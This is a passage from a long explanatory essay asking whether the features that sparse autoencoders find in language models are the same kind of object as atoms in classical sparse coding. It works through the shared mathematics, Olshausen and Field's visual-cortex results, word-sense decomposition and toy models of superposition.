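# Are the features that dictionary learning finds in language models the same kind of object as features in sparse coding?

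## The question and the mathematics both sides share

Sparse coding describes each data point as a weighted sum of a few elements from a large dictionary, which is learned from the data. Neuroscientists developed it in the 1990s to describe photographs of natural scenes, and as a hypothesis about how the visual cortex encodes what the eye receives. Since 2023, researchers who study the internals of language models have applied the same mathematics to the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Both groups call what they find "features".

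The shared word "feature" is poor evidence that sparse coding and dictionary learning on language models find the same kind of object. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability research, point out that "feature" refers to different things in different papers, which makes results hard to compare. For language models alone, their list includes a single neuron, a direction, an element of a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). As a description of data, a dictionary is good if it rebuilds the data well from few elements. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that people who fit a dictionary to a language model also claim that its elements estimate a representation the model already had. That claim can be false even if the dictionary describes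 the data very well.

### Activations as data

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. Researchers often take activations from the residual stream, where each one is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

The residual stream vector for each token has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small open model, and 1,024 in Pythia-410M. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) fitted some of their dictionaries to about 7 million of these vectors from a single layer of Pythia-410M. Each data point is one token in its context, whereas in the image work it is a small patch of pixels.

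The individual numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret because many neurons respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection, a property called polysemanticity. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than the vector has numbers by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. If that is right, the readable units are these directions rather than individual neurons.

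### The template

Write x for a data point, a vector with n entries. A dictionary D is a matrix with m columns, and each column is an atom: a direction in the same space as x. The code z is a list of m coefficients, one per atom, of which only about k are nonzero. The template is

x ≈ Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, with k much smaller than m.

Sparse coding, in the strict sense, means solving an optimisation problem to find the code z for a given data point x and dictionary D. Dictionary learning means estimating both D and the codes from many data points.

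Both sides agree that the two fields use this formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the two as one mathematical template with different data points. Cunningham and colleagues call their task equivalent to the older problem of sparse dictionary learning.

In both fields the dictionary is usually overcomplete. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, define this as having more code elements than the input has effective dimensions, or m > n in the notation here. The atoms then cannot all be orthogonal, and as long as they span the space, every x has infinitely many exact codes. Sparsity is the second criterion used to choose among them, since they all reconstruct x equally well.

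Sparsity is commonly measured in two ways. The L0 measure counts the nonzero coefficients, which is what "few atoms" literally means. Finding the code with the smallest count is intractable in general, because it requires a search over combinations of atoms. The count is also useless for gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the derivative of the count is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't indicate which way to adjust a coefficient. The L1 measure adds up the magnitudes of the coefficients, so it does respond to small changes. For a fixed dictionary, it also turns the search into a convex problem, which standard algorithms solve. Under suitable conditions on the dictionary, the two measures select the same code.

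Making an atom ten times longer and its coefficient ten times smaller leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the L1 penalty on that coefficient by a factor of ten. The usual fix is to hold every atom at length 1.

### An example with three atoms

Take n = 2 and m = 3, with atoms

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, 1)/√2,

all of length 1, and the data point x = (1, 1). One exact code is x = d₁ + d₂. It uses two atoms, and its L1 cost is 1 + 1 = 2. Another is x = √2·d₃, which uses one atom at a cost of √2, or about 1.41. Every other exact code mixes all three: for any number t, the coefficients (1 − t/√2, 1 − t/√2, t) rebuild x perfectly. As t rises from 0 to √2 the L1 cost falls steadily from 2 to 1.41, and beyond that it rises again. So both measures favour √2·d₃.

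In practice, sparse coding allows some reconstruction error. The usual objective adds the squared error to λ times the L1 norm of the code, where λ sets the weight on sparsity. In the example, for small λ, the best code still uses d₃ alone, but its coefficient drops to √2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the coefficient is 1.31 instead of 1.41. This effect, in which the penalty makes an atom's coefficient too small even when the atom is the right one, is called shrinkage.

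Suppose d₁ stands for "this text is in French", d₂ for "this text is about law", and d₃ for "this is French legal text". The sparsest code of x uses only d₃, where a reader might have listed both d₁ and d₂. Shi and colleagues describe the same pressure in real dictionaries, where a single unit for a conjunction gives a sparser code than separate units for its two parts.

Whether the sparsest code is a mistake depends on what a feature is supposed to be. If a feature is an element of the shortest description of x, then d₃ is the feature present and the sparsest code is correct. If a feature is one of the ingredients that went into x, the answer depends on whether the process that produced x added d₁ and d₂ or wrote d₃ directly. Both processes give the point (1, 1), so x alone doesn't show which one occurred.

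### The sparse autoencoder

For language models the standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a small neural network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a wide hidden layer in which most units are zero. Its first half, the encoder, computes the code:

z = σ(Wx + b).

Here W is a matrix with one row per hidden unit, b is a vector of offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation:

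x̂ = Dz + c,

where c is a constant offset and the columns of D serve as atoms. Two choices of σ are common. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, with k commonly between 32 and 150 according to Barez and colleagues. With ReLU, training minimises the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

which is the objective from the example, now summed over a whole corpus and adjusting W, b, D and c at once. TopK fixes the number of active units directly, so it needs no L1 term and avoids the shrinkage that comes with one.

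Suppose that, in the example, the encoder's rows equal the atoms, as in Cunningham and colleagues' design, and the offsets are zero. Multiplying x = (1, 1) by these rows gives (1, 1, √2). TopK with k = 1 keeps only the last value, and the decoder returns √2·d₃ = (1, 1), with no error. The autoencoder finds this sparse code with one matrix multiplication and one comparison of the resulting values. A classical method would run a separate optimisation for each x, which becomes too slow at the scale of language models.

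Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million hidden units. On an average token fewer than 300 units were active, which for the largest SAE is fewer than one in 100,000. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the error covered by the "≈" in the template was up to 35% of the variance.

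The researchers choose the width m, so 34 million is not the number of features found. About 65% of the units in the largest SAE never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens. Shi and colleagues call the hidden units "latents" for a related reason. A study has to show whether a given unit matches anything the language model represents, and calling the unit a feature from the start assumes that it does.

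### Four things called a feature

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also uses "features" in more than one sense. Templeton and colleagues first apply the word to the meaningful concepts that a network represents, then to the units of the SAE's hidden layer. They call the decoder's columns "feature directions" and the sizes of the coefficients "feature activations." Their best-known latent, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, therefore involves four different objects: the concept of the bridge, a hidden unit, a decoder column, and the size of a coefficient.

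| What "feature" can mean | In the notation | For the bridge latent |
|---|---|---|
| The atom | dᵢ, a column of D | One fixed direction in the space of activations, the same for every input |
| The coefficient | zᵢ, an entry of z | A number for one token, zero for nearly all tokens |
| The input pattern that switches the unit on | The set of inputs for which zᵢ > 0 | Passages that mention or describe the bridge, and also pictures of it |
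| The property in the world | Not in the formula | The fact that a text or picture concerns the Golden Gate Bridge |

When these agree, treating them as interchangeable does no harm, but they can differ. In most SAEs, the encoder's row for a latent and the latent's atom are separate sets of learned parameters, so the direction that activates the latent need not be the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two to be equal, partly to remove doubt about which was "the" learned direction. Neuroscientists have long used the term "receptive field" for the input side, meaning the pattern to which a unit responds.

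A large coefficient does not always mean that the input has a large amount of the property, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cautions.

The gap between input pattern and property is perhaps the easiest one to overlook, because a short label hides it. One latent that Cunningham and colleagues examined in detail is active almost only on apostrophes, but it is inactive on many of them. Other latents cover some of those, such as the ones in "we'll" and "don't". The label "the apostrophe feature" therefore names a property that the latent tracks only in part. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a worse mismatch in its title, and treats the relation between such features and human concepts as an open question.

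Some authors have tried to standardize the vocabulary, but their definitions differ. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses "feature" for a pattern in the input, "feature vector" for the direction, and "feature activation" for the coefficient. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the uses of SAEs, define a feature as one of the numbers that represent an input. They use "concept" for the property, and call a feature "interpretable" if its values follow a single concept. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature is a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model handles it.

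These definitions classify some latents differently. Suppose a latent is active exactly when a text is in French, but removing it doesn't change the model's output. It would be an interpretable feature under Peng and colleagues' definition, but not a feature at all under Barez and colleagues' definition.

The ultimate goal of most of this research is to find model features, which are variables that the language model itself represents and uses. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly distinguish "network features", which are unknown, from "dictionary features", which are the atoms that training produces. They aim for a dictionary in which every network feature has a close match, but nothing in the template guarantees this.

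### What "the same kind of object" could mean

On its weakest reading, the question is only whether both kinds of feature satisfy the same formula, x ≈ Dz. They do, so theorems about the formula apply to both wherever the theorems' assumptions hold. But the formula is easy to satisfy. It can be fitted to share prices or rainfall records as readily as to images or activations, and in the three-atom example it allowed infinitely many codes for a single point.

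A stronger reading of the question concerns how the features are found. Two methods can share a template and still select different atoms for a given x, as a solver that weighs whole combinations might differ from an encoder that makes one pass. They can also learn different dictionaries from the same data. Joshi and colleagues stress that an SAE yields a sparse set of directions that reconstructs its training data well, but not necessarily the only such set. If the result depends heavily on the method or on chance, a "feature" may be more a product of the procedure than something in the data.

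On the most demanding reading, the features are the same kind of object only if they play the same role in a system. The hypothesis about visual cortex is that the coefficients are the activity of actual cells, so the brain itself would hold the code z. A language model holds x, but z belongs to an autoencoder trained afterwards, and the model runs without it. An atom could still point along a direction that later layers use, but showing this requires intervening on the model, because the autoencoder could reconstruct x well whether or not they use it.

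These readings need separate tests because confirming one does not confirm the next. For example, two dictionaries could share a formula and a method of discovery even if only one of them described something its system uses.

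## What a feature is in classical sparse coding

The best-known dictionary in sparse coding came from an attempt to explain how neurons respond to images. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to a bar or an edge at one position, at one angle and within a limited range of widths, so neuroscientists call their responses localised, oriented and bandpass. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) tested whether a dictionary for photographs would develop all three properties if the only requirements were to preserve the information in the image and keep the codes sparse.

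Older methods, such as principal component analysis, had failed at this. Principal component analysis finds the mutually orthogonal directions along which the data vary most. On natural scenes, it yields patterns that spread over the whole patch, and hardly any of them resemble a known cell. It yields the same patterns for images that contain the usual strength of each frequency but align the frequencies at random, which leaves noise without edges. The patterns therefore reflect how much of each frequency a scene contains, but not its lines and edges.

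### From photographs to atoms

Olshausen and Field took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, so x is a list of n = 256 brightness values. They first filtered the photographs, because most of the variance in a natural scene lies in its coarse patterns, and minimizing the squared error would otherwise mainly fit the dictionary to those patterns. The filter whitens the photographs, meaning it evens out the variance between coarse and fine patterns. It also removes the finest detail, where the square pixel grid causes distortions.

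The model of a patch is

x = Dz + ε,

where ε is noise, the part of the patch that the atoms don't account for. To find the code for a patch, Olshausen and Field minimise an energy:

E = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ S(zᵢ/σ).

This is the usual objective with a more general penalty, S, in place of the L1 norm. S penalizes spread-out codes more than sparse codes of the same length, and σ sets the scale of the coefficients. Olshausen and Field tried |u|, log(1 + u²) and −exp(−u²) for S, with similar results. With log(1 + u²) and σ = 1, the total penalty is 0.69 for the code (1, 0) and 0.81 for (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length.

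Minimising E for a fixed dictionary means letting each coefficient change until it settles. Up to a constant factor absorbed into λ,

rate of change of zᵢ = dᵢ·x − Σⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)zⱼ − (λ/σ)S′(zᵢ/σ).

The term dᵢ·x measures how well the atom matches the patch. The sum subtracts what the current code already supplies along dᵢ, including contributions from overlapping atoms, an effect called explaining away. The last term pulls the coefficient towards zero.

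Once the code has settled, the atoms themselves change:

Δdᵢ = η ⟨zᵢ(x − Dz)⟩,

where η is a small step size and the brackets denote an average over patches. Each atom moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed on the patches that used it. Left alone, this rule makes the atoms grow without bound, since longer atoms lower the penalty. Olshausen and Field adjusted the lengths to keep the variance of every coefficient equal, instead of fixing every atom at length 1.

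They first tested the algorithm on artificial images made from known ingredients, which were single pixels, gratings, or overlapping striped patches. Starting from random atoms, it recovered the ingredients in each case. On the photographs, it reached a stable solution after about 400,000 patch presentations. Apart from some coarse patterns, the vast majority of the 192 atoms were well localised, and they were also oriented and selective for scale. They look like short edges or small patches of stripes.

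The match with simple cells was reasonable but not exact. The atoms had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, where an octave is a doubling of spatial frequency, and were about 1.3 times as long as they were wide. Simple cells have an average bandwidth of about 1.5 octaves and are about twice as long as they are wide. Olshausen and Field thought the result unsurprising, because natural images contain localised, oriented structure. Training used no recordings from neurons, so the atoms primarily describe a regularity of photographs.

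The 1996 dictionary, with 192 atoms for 256-pixel patches, was probably not overcomplete. Olshausen (2001), in *Visual Systems*, estimates that filtered patches of 12 by 12 pixels occupy about three quarters of their dimensions. If the same share applies to the 1996 patches, they had about 192 effective dimensions, one per atom. The later dictionary that Olshausen presents, with 200 atoms for the 12-by-12 patches, is overcomplete, with nearly twice as many atoms as effective dimensions.

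### The energy as a negative log posterior

E looks like an engineering compromise between accuracy and sparsity, but it also follows from a probabilistic model of how patches arise. Suppose the noise in each pixel is Gaussian with variance v. The probability of a patch given its code is then

P(x | z) ∝ exp(−‖x − Dz‖² / 2v).

Suppose also that the coefficients are independent of one another, and that each is usually near zero and occasionally large. This is the sparse prior, the distribution of codes before anyone has seen the patch:

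P(z) ∝ exp(−β Σᵢ S(zᵢ/σ)),

where β sets how strongly the prior favours small coefficients. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the patch (the posterior) is proportional to the product of these two. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives

−log P(z | x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / 2v + β Σᵢ S(zᵢ/σ) + constant.

Multiplying by 2v turns the right-hand side into E plus a constant, with λ = 2vβ. The code with the lowest energy is therefore the most probable code for that patch under the model. This also means λ should be larger if the data are noisier or if the prior is more sharply concentrated near zero.

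Choosing S(u) = |u| makes the prior a Laplacian distribution and the penalty the L1 norm. Choosing log(1 + u²) gives a Cauchy-type prior, which has heavier tails. But −exp(−u²) doesn't give a proper distribution, because exp(−βS) levels off above zero for large coefficients and so its integral is infinite. Olshausen and Field got similar atoms with all three, so the atoms don't seem to depend on the penalty corresponding to a proper prior.

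In the three-atom example, the codes d₁ + d₂ and √2·d₃ both rebuild x = (1, 1) exactly, so only the prior distinguishes them. With a Laplacian prior and β = σ = 1, the one-atom code has exp(2 − 1.41) ≈ 1.8 times the probability density of the two-atom code. Keeping only the most probable code discards the information that the preference for it was mild.

### Why an atom is not a receptive field

An atom belongs to a unit's output side and a receptive field to its input side, so comparing a model's atoms with neurons' receptive fields needs justification. Olshausen's justification is that the atoms also serve as the feedforward weights, so the direct input to unit i is dᵢ·x. But this input is only one of the three terms that determine the coefficient.

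The pattern a unit contributes and the pattern it responds to can differ even in a purely linear system. If we use only d₁ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2 from the three-atom example, and ignore noise and sparsity, every point (p, q) has exactly one code, with coefficients p − q for d₁ and √2·q for d₃. The unit for d₁ contributes the pattern (1, 0) but responds to the pattern (1, −1). Its weight on the second entry is negative because d₃ overlaps with d₁ and already supplies part of the first entry.

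Putting d₂ = (0, 1) back in the dictionary makes it overcomplete, and the response is no longer linear. The code with the smallest L1 norm for (1, 0) is d₁ alone, and for (0, 1) it is d₂ alone. The code for their sum, (1, 1), is √2·d₃, with the units for d₁ and d₂ both silent, whereas a linear response would give d₁ + d₂. No fixed set of weights can describe the unit for d₁, because (0, 1) has no effect on it alone but switches it off when added to (1, 0).

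Olshausen and Field made this the central case of their 1997 paper. When atoms overlap, a sparse code uses only those needed to represent a given input, so the response is not a linear function of the input. They offered this as a possible explanation of weak nonlinearities that physiologists had observed in simple cells. The same reasoning predicts particular interactions between units when an animal views natural scenes.

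The sparse prior is as important here as the overlap. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, point out that a Gaussian prior makes the most probable code a linear function of x when there is no noise. For x = (1, 1) in the three-atom dictionary, that code is (0.5, 0.5, 0.71), which uses every atom.

Olshausen and Field mapped the receptive fields of some units in the 1996 model much as a physiologist would, by presenting a single spot at every position. The receptive fields were very similar in form to the atoms, though the units were more selective. Olshausen later measured a unit's receptive field with random noise patterns and used it to predict the unit's response to natural images. The actual response tended to be smaller than predicted when the prediction was small, and larger than predicted when it was large. Olshausen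 adds that "receptive field" is not well defined among physiologists. Some use it to mean a neuron's feedforward weights, but what they measure also reflects the influence of many other neurons.

### Atoms as causes

Taken at face value, x = Dz + ε is a claim about where the data came from. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, treat the dictionary as part of a probabilistic model and look for the D that makes the observed data most probable. This requires adding up over all the codes that could have produced each data point:

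P(x | D) = ∫ P(x | z, D) P(z) dz.

The integral has no simple solution for an overcomplete dictionary with a sparse prior, so they approximate it with a Gaussian centred on the most probable code. The 1996 algorithm is cruder because it ignores all of the posterior except the most probable code.

On this reading, an atom is one of the independent ingredients that some process added together to make x. We can check this claim when the ingredients are known. Lewicki and Sejnowski generated two-dimensional data from three sources, and then four, which is like recording four speakers with two microphones. In every case the learned atoms pointed in the true directions, although the estimates of their lengths were less precise. Recovering the coefficients, which are the sources' individual values, is harder because mixing four signals into two channels loses information, so the coefficients can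 be partly guesses even when the atoms are right.

For photographs, nobody has a list of true atoms to check against, and the model's assumptions are doubtful. Objects in a scene hide one another, whereas the model adds atoms together. Lewicki and Olshausen found that the Laplacian prior poorly fit the coefficients they obtained. They also found that the estimated number of bits needed to encode an image rose from 4.69 per pixel with a complete dictionary to 6.28 with one twice as large. They had expected the larger dictionary to model the data better, since its atoms can be more specialised. They suggest that it probably did worse because the coefficients become less independent as atoms are added, which makes the model's assumption of independence less accurate.

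The causal reading still has some meaning for images. Olshausen uses it to argue for overcompleteness, because an image could have more causes than pixels. But the actual causes of a 12-by-12 patch are things like a branch, its shadow and the light, and a short edge in the patch is at best a small piece of these.

### Atoms as codewords

Engineers who compress or repair images can use the same dictionaries without any view about what produced the images. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, describe the signal-processing approach as approximating each signal by a few "prototypes" from a dictionary. For a long time people designed these dictionaries by hand. The standard example is a set of wavelets, small wave patterns that are stretched and shifted copies of one another. A wavelet dictionary was useful as long as a few wavelets could approximate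 a photograph well, even if wavelets had no part in producing it.

If the atoms are orthogonal and have length 1, the best code with k atoms is easy to find. One computes dᵢ·x for every atom, keeps the k values largest in magnitude and sets the rest to zero. A TopK sparse autoencoder whose encoder rows equal its atoms does the same, except in how it treats negative values. If the atoms are not orthogonal, this method is no longer guaranteed to find the best code.

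Matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced in 1993, is a classical method for overlapping atoms. It picks the atom that best matches x, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. For x = (2, 1) in the three-atom example, the matches are 2, 1 and 2.12, so it picks d₃ first. The remainder is (0.5, −0.5), which takes two more steps, and the final code is

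2.12·d₃ + 0.5·d₁ − 0.5·d₂.

This rebuilds x perfectly, but it uses three atoms when two are enough, since x also equals d₁ + √2·d₃. With the earlier labels, it means that a French legal text contains minus half a unit of "about law". That makes little sense as a description of the text, but as a set of instructions for rebuilding x, its only flaw is the extra atom.

K-SVD, which Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published in 2006, learns the dictionary as well. It alternates between finding a sparse code for every data point with the atoms fixed, usually with a variant of matching pursuit, and revising the atoms one at a time. To revise an atom, it takes the data points that use it, subtracts the other atoms' contributions, and computes the single direction that best fits the remainders. That direction becomes the new atom, and the fit also gives its new coefficients. The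 direction comes from a matrix calculation called the singular value decomposition, the "SVD" in the name.

People judge such a dictionary by how well it performs tasks such as removing noise and compressing images. Lewicki and Olshausen added noise to an image and used a learned dictionary to remove it. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 3.9 to 9.5 decibels, which they call a slight improvement over the 8.6 from a standard filter. In their comparison, encoding natural images took 4.69 bits per pixel with learned atoms, 5.48 with the wave patterns of Fourier analysis, and 5.79 with raw pixels. But atoms are only good for a particular kind of data. On artificial images made of independent pixels the order reversed, with the atoms learned from natural images taking 7.45 bits per pixel and raw pixels 4.89.

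Codewords and causes are connected, which may be why people confuse them. By Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, a code based on a wrong model of the data is longer on average than it needs to be, and the excess disappears only when the model's distribution matches the true one. A shorter code is therefore some evidence for a better model, but only of the distribution as a whole. Whether each atom also corresponds to a separate cause depends on whether some other dictionary could do equally well.

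### Atoms as neurons

Neither of the other readings depends on the hypothesis that V1 neurons carry the coefficients. Even under that hypothesis, a firing rate can't always equal a coefficient, because coefficients can be negative and firing rates can't. A neuron might therefore carry only the positive part of a coefficient.

The shapes of the atoms were the original evidence, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear. Olshausen notes that similar atoms emerge from methods that require independent coefficients but don't explicitly require sparsity. The atoms also differ from measured V1 cells. Lewicki and Olshausen's atoms had bandwidths of 1.7 to 1.8 octaves, compared with 1 to 1.5 for the cells, and were less elongated. Most of their atoms were tuned to fine detail, whereas most recorded V1 cells respond best to medium or coarse patterns. Some of this mismatch might be an artefact,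 because cells tuned to fine detail are harder to isolate in recordings and the model's receptive fields could be sharper than its atoms.

*Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* reports a better result for learned atoms, using them as the first stage of networks that predict the responses of macaque V1 neurons. Atoms from a convolutional form of sparse coding, in which each atom can appear at any position, worked much better than the standard hand-designed Gabor patterns (stripes under a bell-shaped window), especially for neurons that prefer complex shapes. This supports the learned atoms as a description of what V1 neurons respond to. It is weaker evidence that the neurons compute a sparse code, because the networks use the atoms as ordinary filters.

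Recordings show that V1 activity is sparse. Tang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, imaged 1,225 neurons in one awake macaque and 982 in another while showing them 2,250 natural images. For a typical image, only about 0.5% of the neurons responded above half of their own peak. Many of these neurons were also highly selective. One responded most when its receptive field covered the lower rim of a cat's eye, and tests with artificial patterns confirmed that it preferred that curve. The 1996 dictionary has no feature this specialised, though a much larger one might. Tang and colleagues cite estimates that V1 has at least 200 times as many neurons as inputs.

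The 0.5% figure shouldn't be read as the share of nonzero coefficients, however. Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify which image a monkey was viewing. Using all the responses, it was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% by chance. Using only the strongest 0.5% of responses, it was about half as accurate. Reaching 99% of the full accuracy took the strongest 40% of responses in one monkey and 30% in the other. A few neurons carry a disproportionate share of the information, but many weaker responses carry some too. This fits a heavy-tailed prior better than a strict limit of k active units.

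Sparse responses could also come from selective neurons that don't compete with each other. Sparse coding distinctively predicts that a unit's response depends on what else is in the image and which other units can account for it. In *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, Vinje and Gallant found roughly this kind of dependence in awake macaques. They stimulated the region around a neuron's classical receptive field, where a stimulus can change the neuron's response but can't evoke one alone. This made individual neurons more selective and the population's activity sparser, and it strongly decorrelated pairs of neurons. These effects are consistent with neurons competing to explain an image, but other interactions between neighbours could also produce them.

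Simple cells respond nonlinearly in the way the model predicts, but Olshausen also cautions that a neuron applying a fixed nonlinearity to its own output would do the same. Another difficulty is that the coefficients need time to settle, and the image on the retina would probably change before they did. In response, Olshausen extended the atoms over several frames of film, so that each one describes a short movement. The coefficients then become brief, isolated events that resemble a neuron's spikes. But Olshausen calls the resemblance only qualitative, and computing these coefficients requires future frames, which a neuron would not have.

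More recent evidence supports the general idea that V1 infers what is in a scene. *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response (2025)* uses a model in which the variability that neurons share reflects uncertainty about the image. The model predicts that enlarging an image reduces correlations between neurons with overlapping receptive fields and increases them between neurons whose fields are offset. Recordings from macaque V1 confirmed both predictions. Sparse coding belongs to the same broad family of models, but the 1996 version keeps only the single most probable code and so doesn't represent uncertainty. Evidence for probabilistic inference in V1 therefore doesn't necessarily support that version.

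The same set of atoms can do well on one of these readings and badly on another. Lewicki and Olshausen's complete dictionary encoded natural images in fewer bits than any of the hand-designed ones, so its atoms are good codewords. They are doubtful as causes, because the model's independence assumption doesn't hold well for photographs, and they match V1 neurons only in part. "Feature" in sparse coding therefore covers at least three kinds of object: an ingredient of the data, an element of a useful description, and the contribution of a cell. A language-model feature could be the same kind of object as one of these but not the others.

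## What a feature is under the superposition hypothesis

Sparse coding reached language through word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector of a few hundred numbers. Methods such as GloVe and word2vec compute these vectors from the words that tend to occur nearby in a large corpus. An ambiguous word like "tie" gets only one vector, which has to cover the garment, the drawn match and the act of fastening. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) explains what such a vector contains.

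### Word senses as a weighted sum

They assumed a simple model of text. At each point in the corpus a hidden vector c describes the current topic, and the probability of a word w is proportional to exp(c·v_w), where v_w is the word's vector. In this model, v_w is approximately the average of the vectors of the surrounding words, after a linear map that is the same for every word. If "tie" means the garment in a fraction α of its occurrences and the drawn match in the rest, the average splits in the same proportions. With a long enough corpus,

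v(tie) ≈ α·v(garment) + (1 − α)·v(match).

The vectors on the right are the ones that training would have produced if someone had labelled the sense of every occurrence.

To test this, Arora and colleagues created ambiguous words by merging random pairs of words into one. They then retrained and compared each new vector with the predicted sum. With 10 merged pairs, the average cosine similarity for GloVe vectors was 0.91, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal. With 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77.

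The formula alone doesn't determine the senses, because infinitely many sums give the same vector. Arora and colleagues therefore assumed that different words share directions, so that the garment sense of "tie" uses the same direction as "jacket". This makes the task sparse coding. Each data point x is a word vector with n = 300, and they used K-SVD to find a dictionary of about 2,000 atoms, of which each word uses at most five. The five for "tie" lie near words for clothing, league seasons, goalless matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera atom is a mistake, as the last one or two often are. In a test of picking a word's true senses from a list of 20 that also included false ones, the method had a precision of 65% and a recall of 75%, about as good as non-native English speakers.

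Others had applied sparse coding to word vectors before. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists several such studies. In one from 2015, people had to spot the word that didn't belong in a group. They were right 57% of the time when the groups were based on the original vectors and 71% of the time when they were based on the sparse codes. By 2021 researchers were also applying sparse coding to the activations of BERT, an early language model.

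The word vector for "tie" combines several senses because it averages over many uses of the word, hardly any of which involve more than one sense. Its coefficients reflect how common each sense is. An activation, by contrast, describes one token in one context, so the features in its sum should all be present together, and each coefficient should reflect how strongly its feature is present in that context.

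### The linear representation hypothesis

For activations, the corresponding claim is the linear representation hypothesis. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state it formally. Take a list of properties of the input, such as "is written in French", and let zᵢ be the value of property i. The hypothesis holds for those properties if there are fixed directions dᵢ such that, across the data,

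x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

This has the same form as sparse coding, but zᵢ must equal the value of a property defined without reference to x, whereas in sparse coding it can be any coefficient that helps rebuild x.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known account of why a network might work this way. A network may need a complicated nonlinear computation to detect that a text is in French, but only the last step, from the values of the properties to the activation, has to be linear. One reason to expect linearity is that a typical layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step. Elhage and colleagues also point out that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features.

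"Toy Models of Superposition" considers three definitions of a feature. The broadest is any function of the input, but this would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". A narrower one is a property that humans understand, but this would exclude anything a network discovered before we did. For example, the protein-structure system AlphaFold might use a chemical pattern that no chemist has described. The paper tentatively settles on a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledges that this is slightly circular. This definition also makes what counts as a feature of one network depend on what a different, hypothetical network would do.

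### Toy models with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Elhage and colleagues built small networks for which they chose the features themselves. The input is a code z with m entries. Each entry is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the code into a vector x with fewer entries, n < m, and then tries to recover it:

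x = Dz, ẑ = ReLU(Dᵀx + b).

Training adjusts D and b to minimise the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The formulas resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, but the order is reversed. A sparse autoencoder starts from a dense x, passes through a sparse code and measures the error in x. The toy network starts from a sparse code, passes through a dense x and measures the error in the code. It needs no sparsity penalty because its inputs are already sparse.

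A network with two dimensions for five features of unequal importance stored more of them when they were active less often. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and did not represent the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

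A version of the network without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions. Up to scaling, its loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖dᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ)².

The first sum falls when the network represents a feature with a direction of length close to 1. The second measures interference, which occurs because reading one feature also picks up any others whose directions overlap with it. Without the ReLU, representing an extra feature always raises the second sum by at least as much as it lowers the first.

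The ReLU removes some of this interference. For example, three directions in a plane can be 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −½. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers all three values exactly from two dimensions. But if all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and x = 0, the same as if none were active. Superposition is therefore useful when features are rarely active together. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a positive overlap of 0.31, which a ReLU alone would let through. The trained networks remove it with a slightly negative b.

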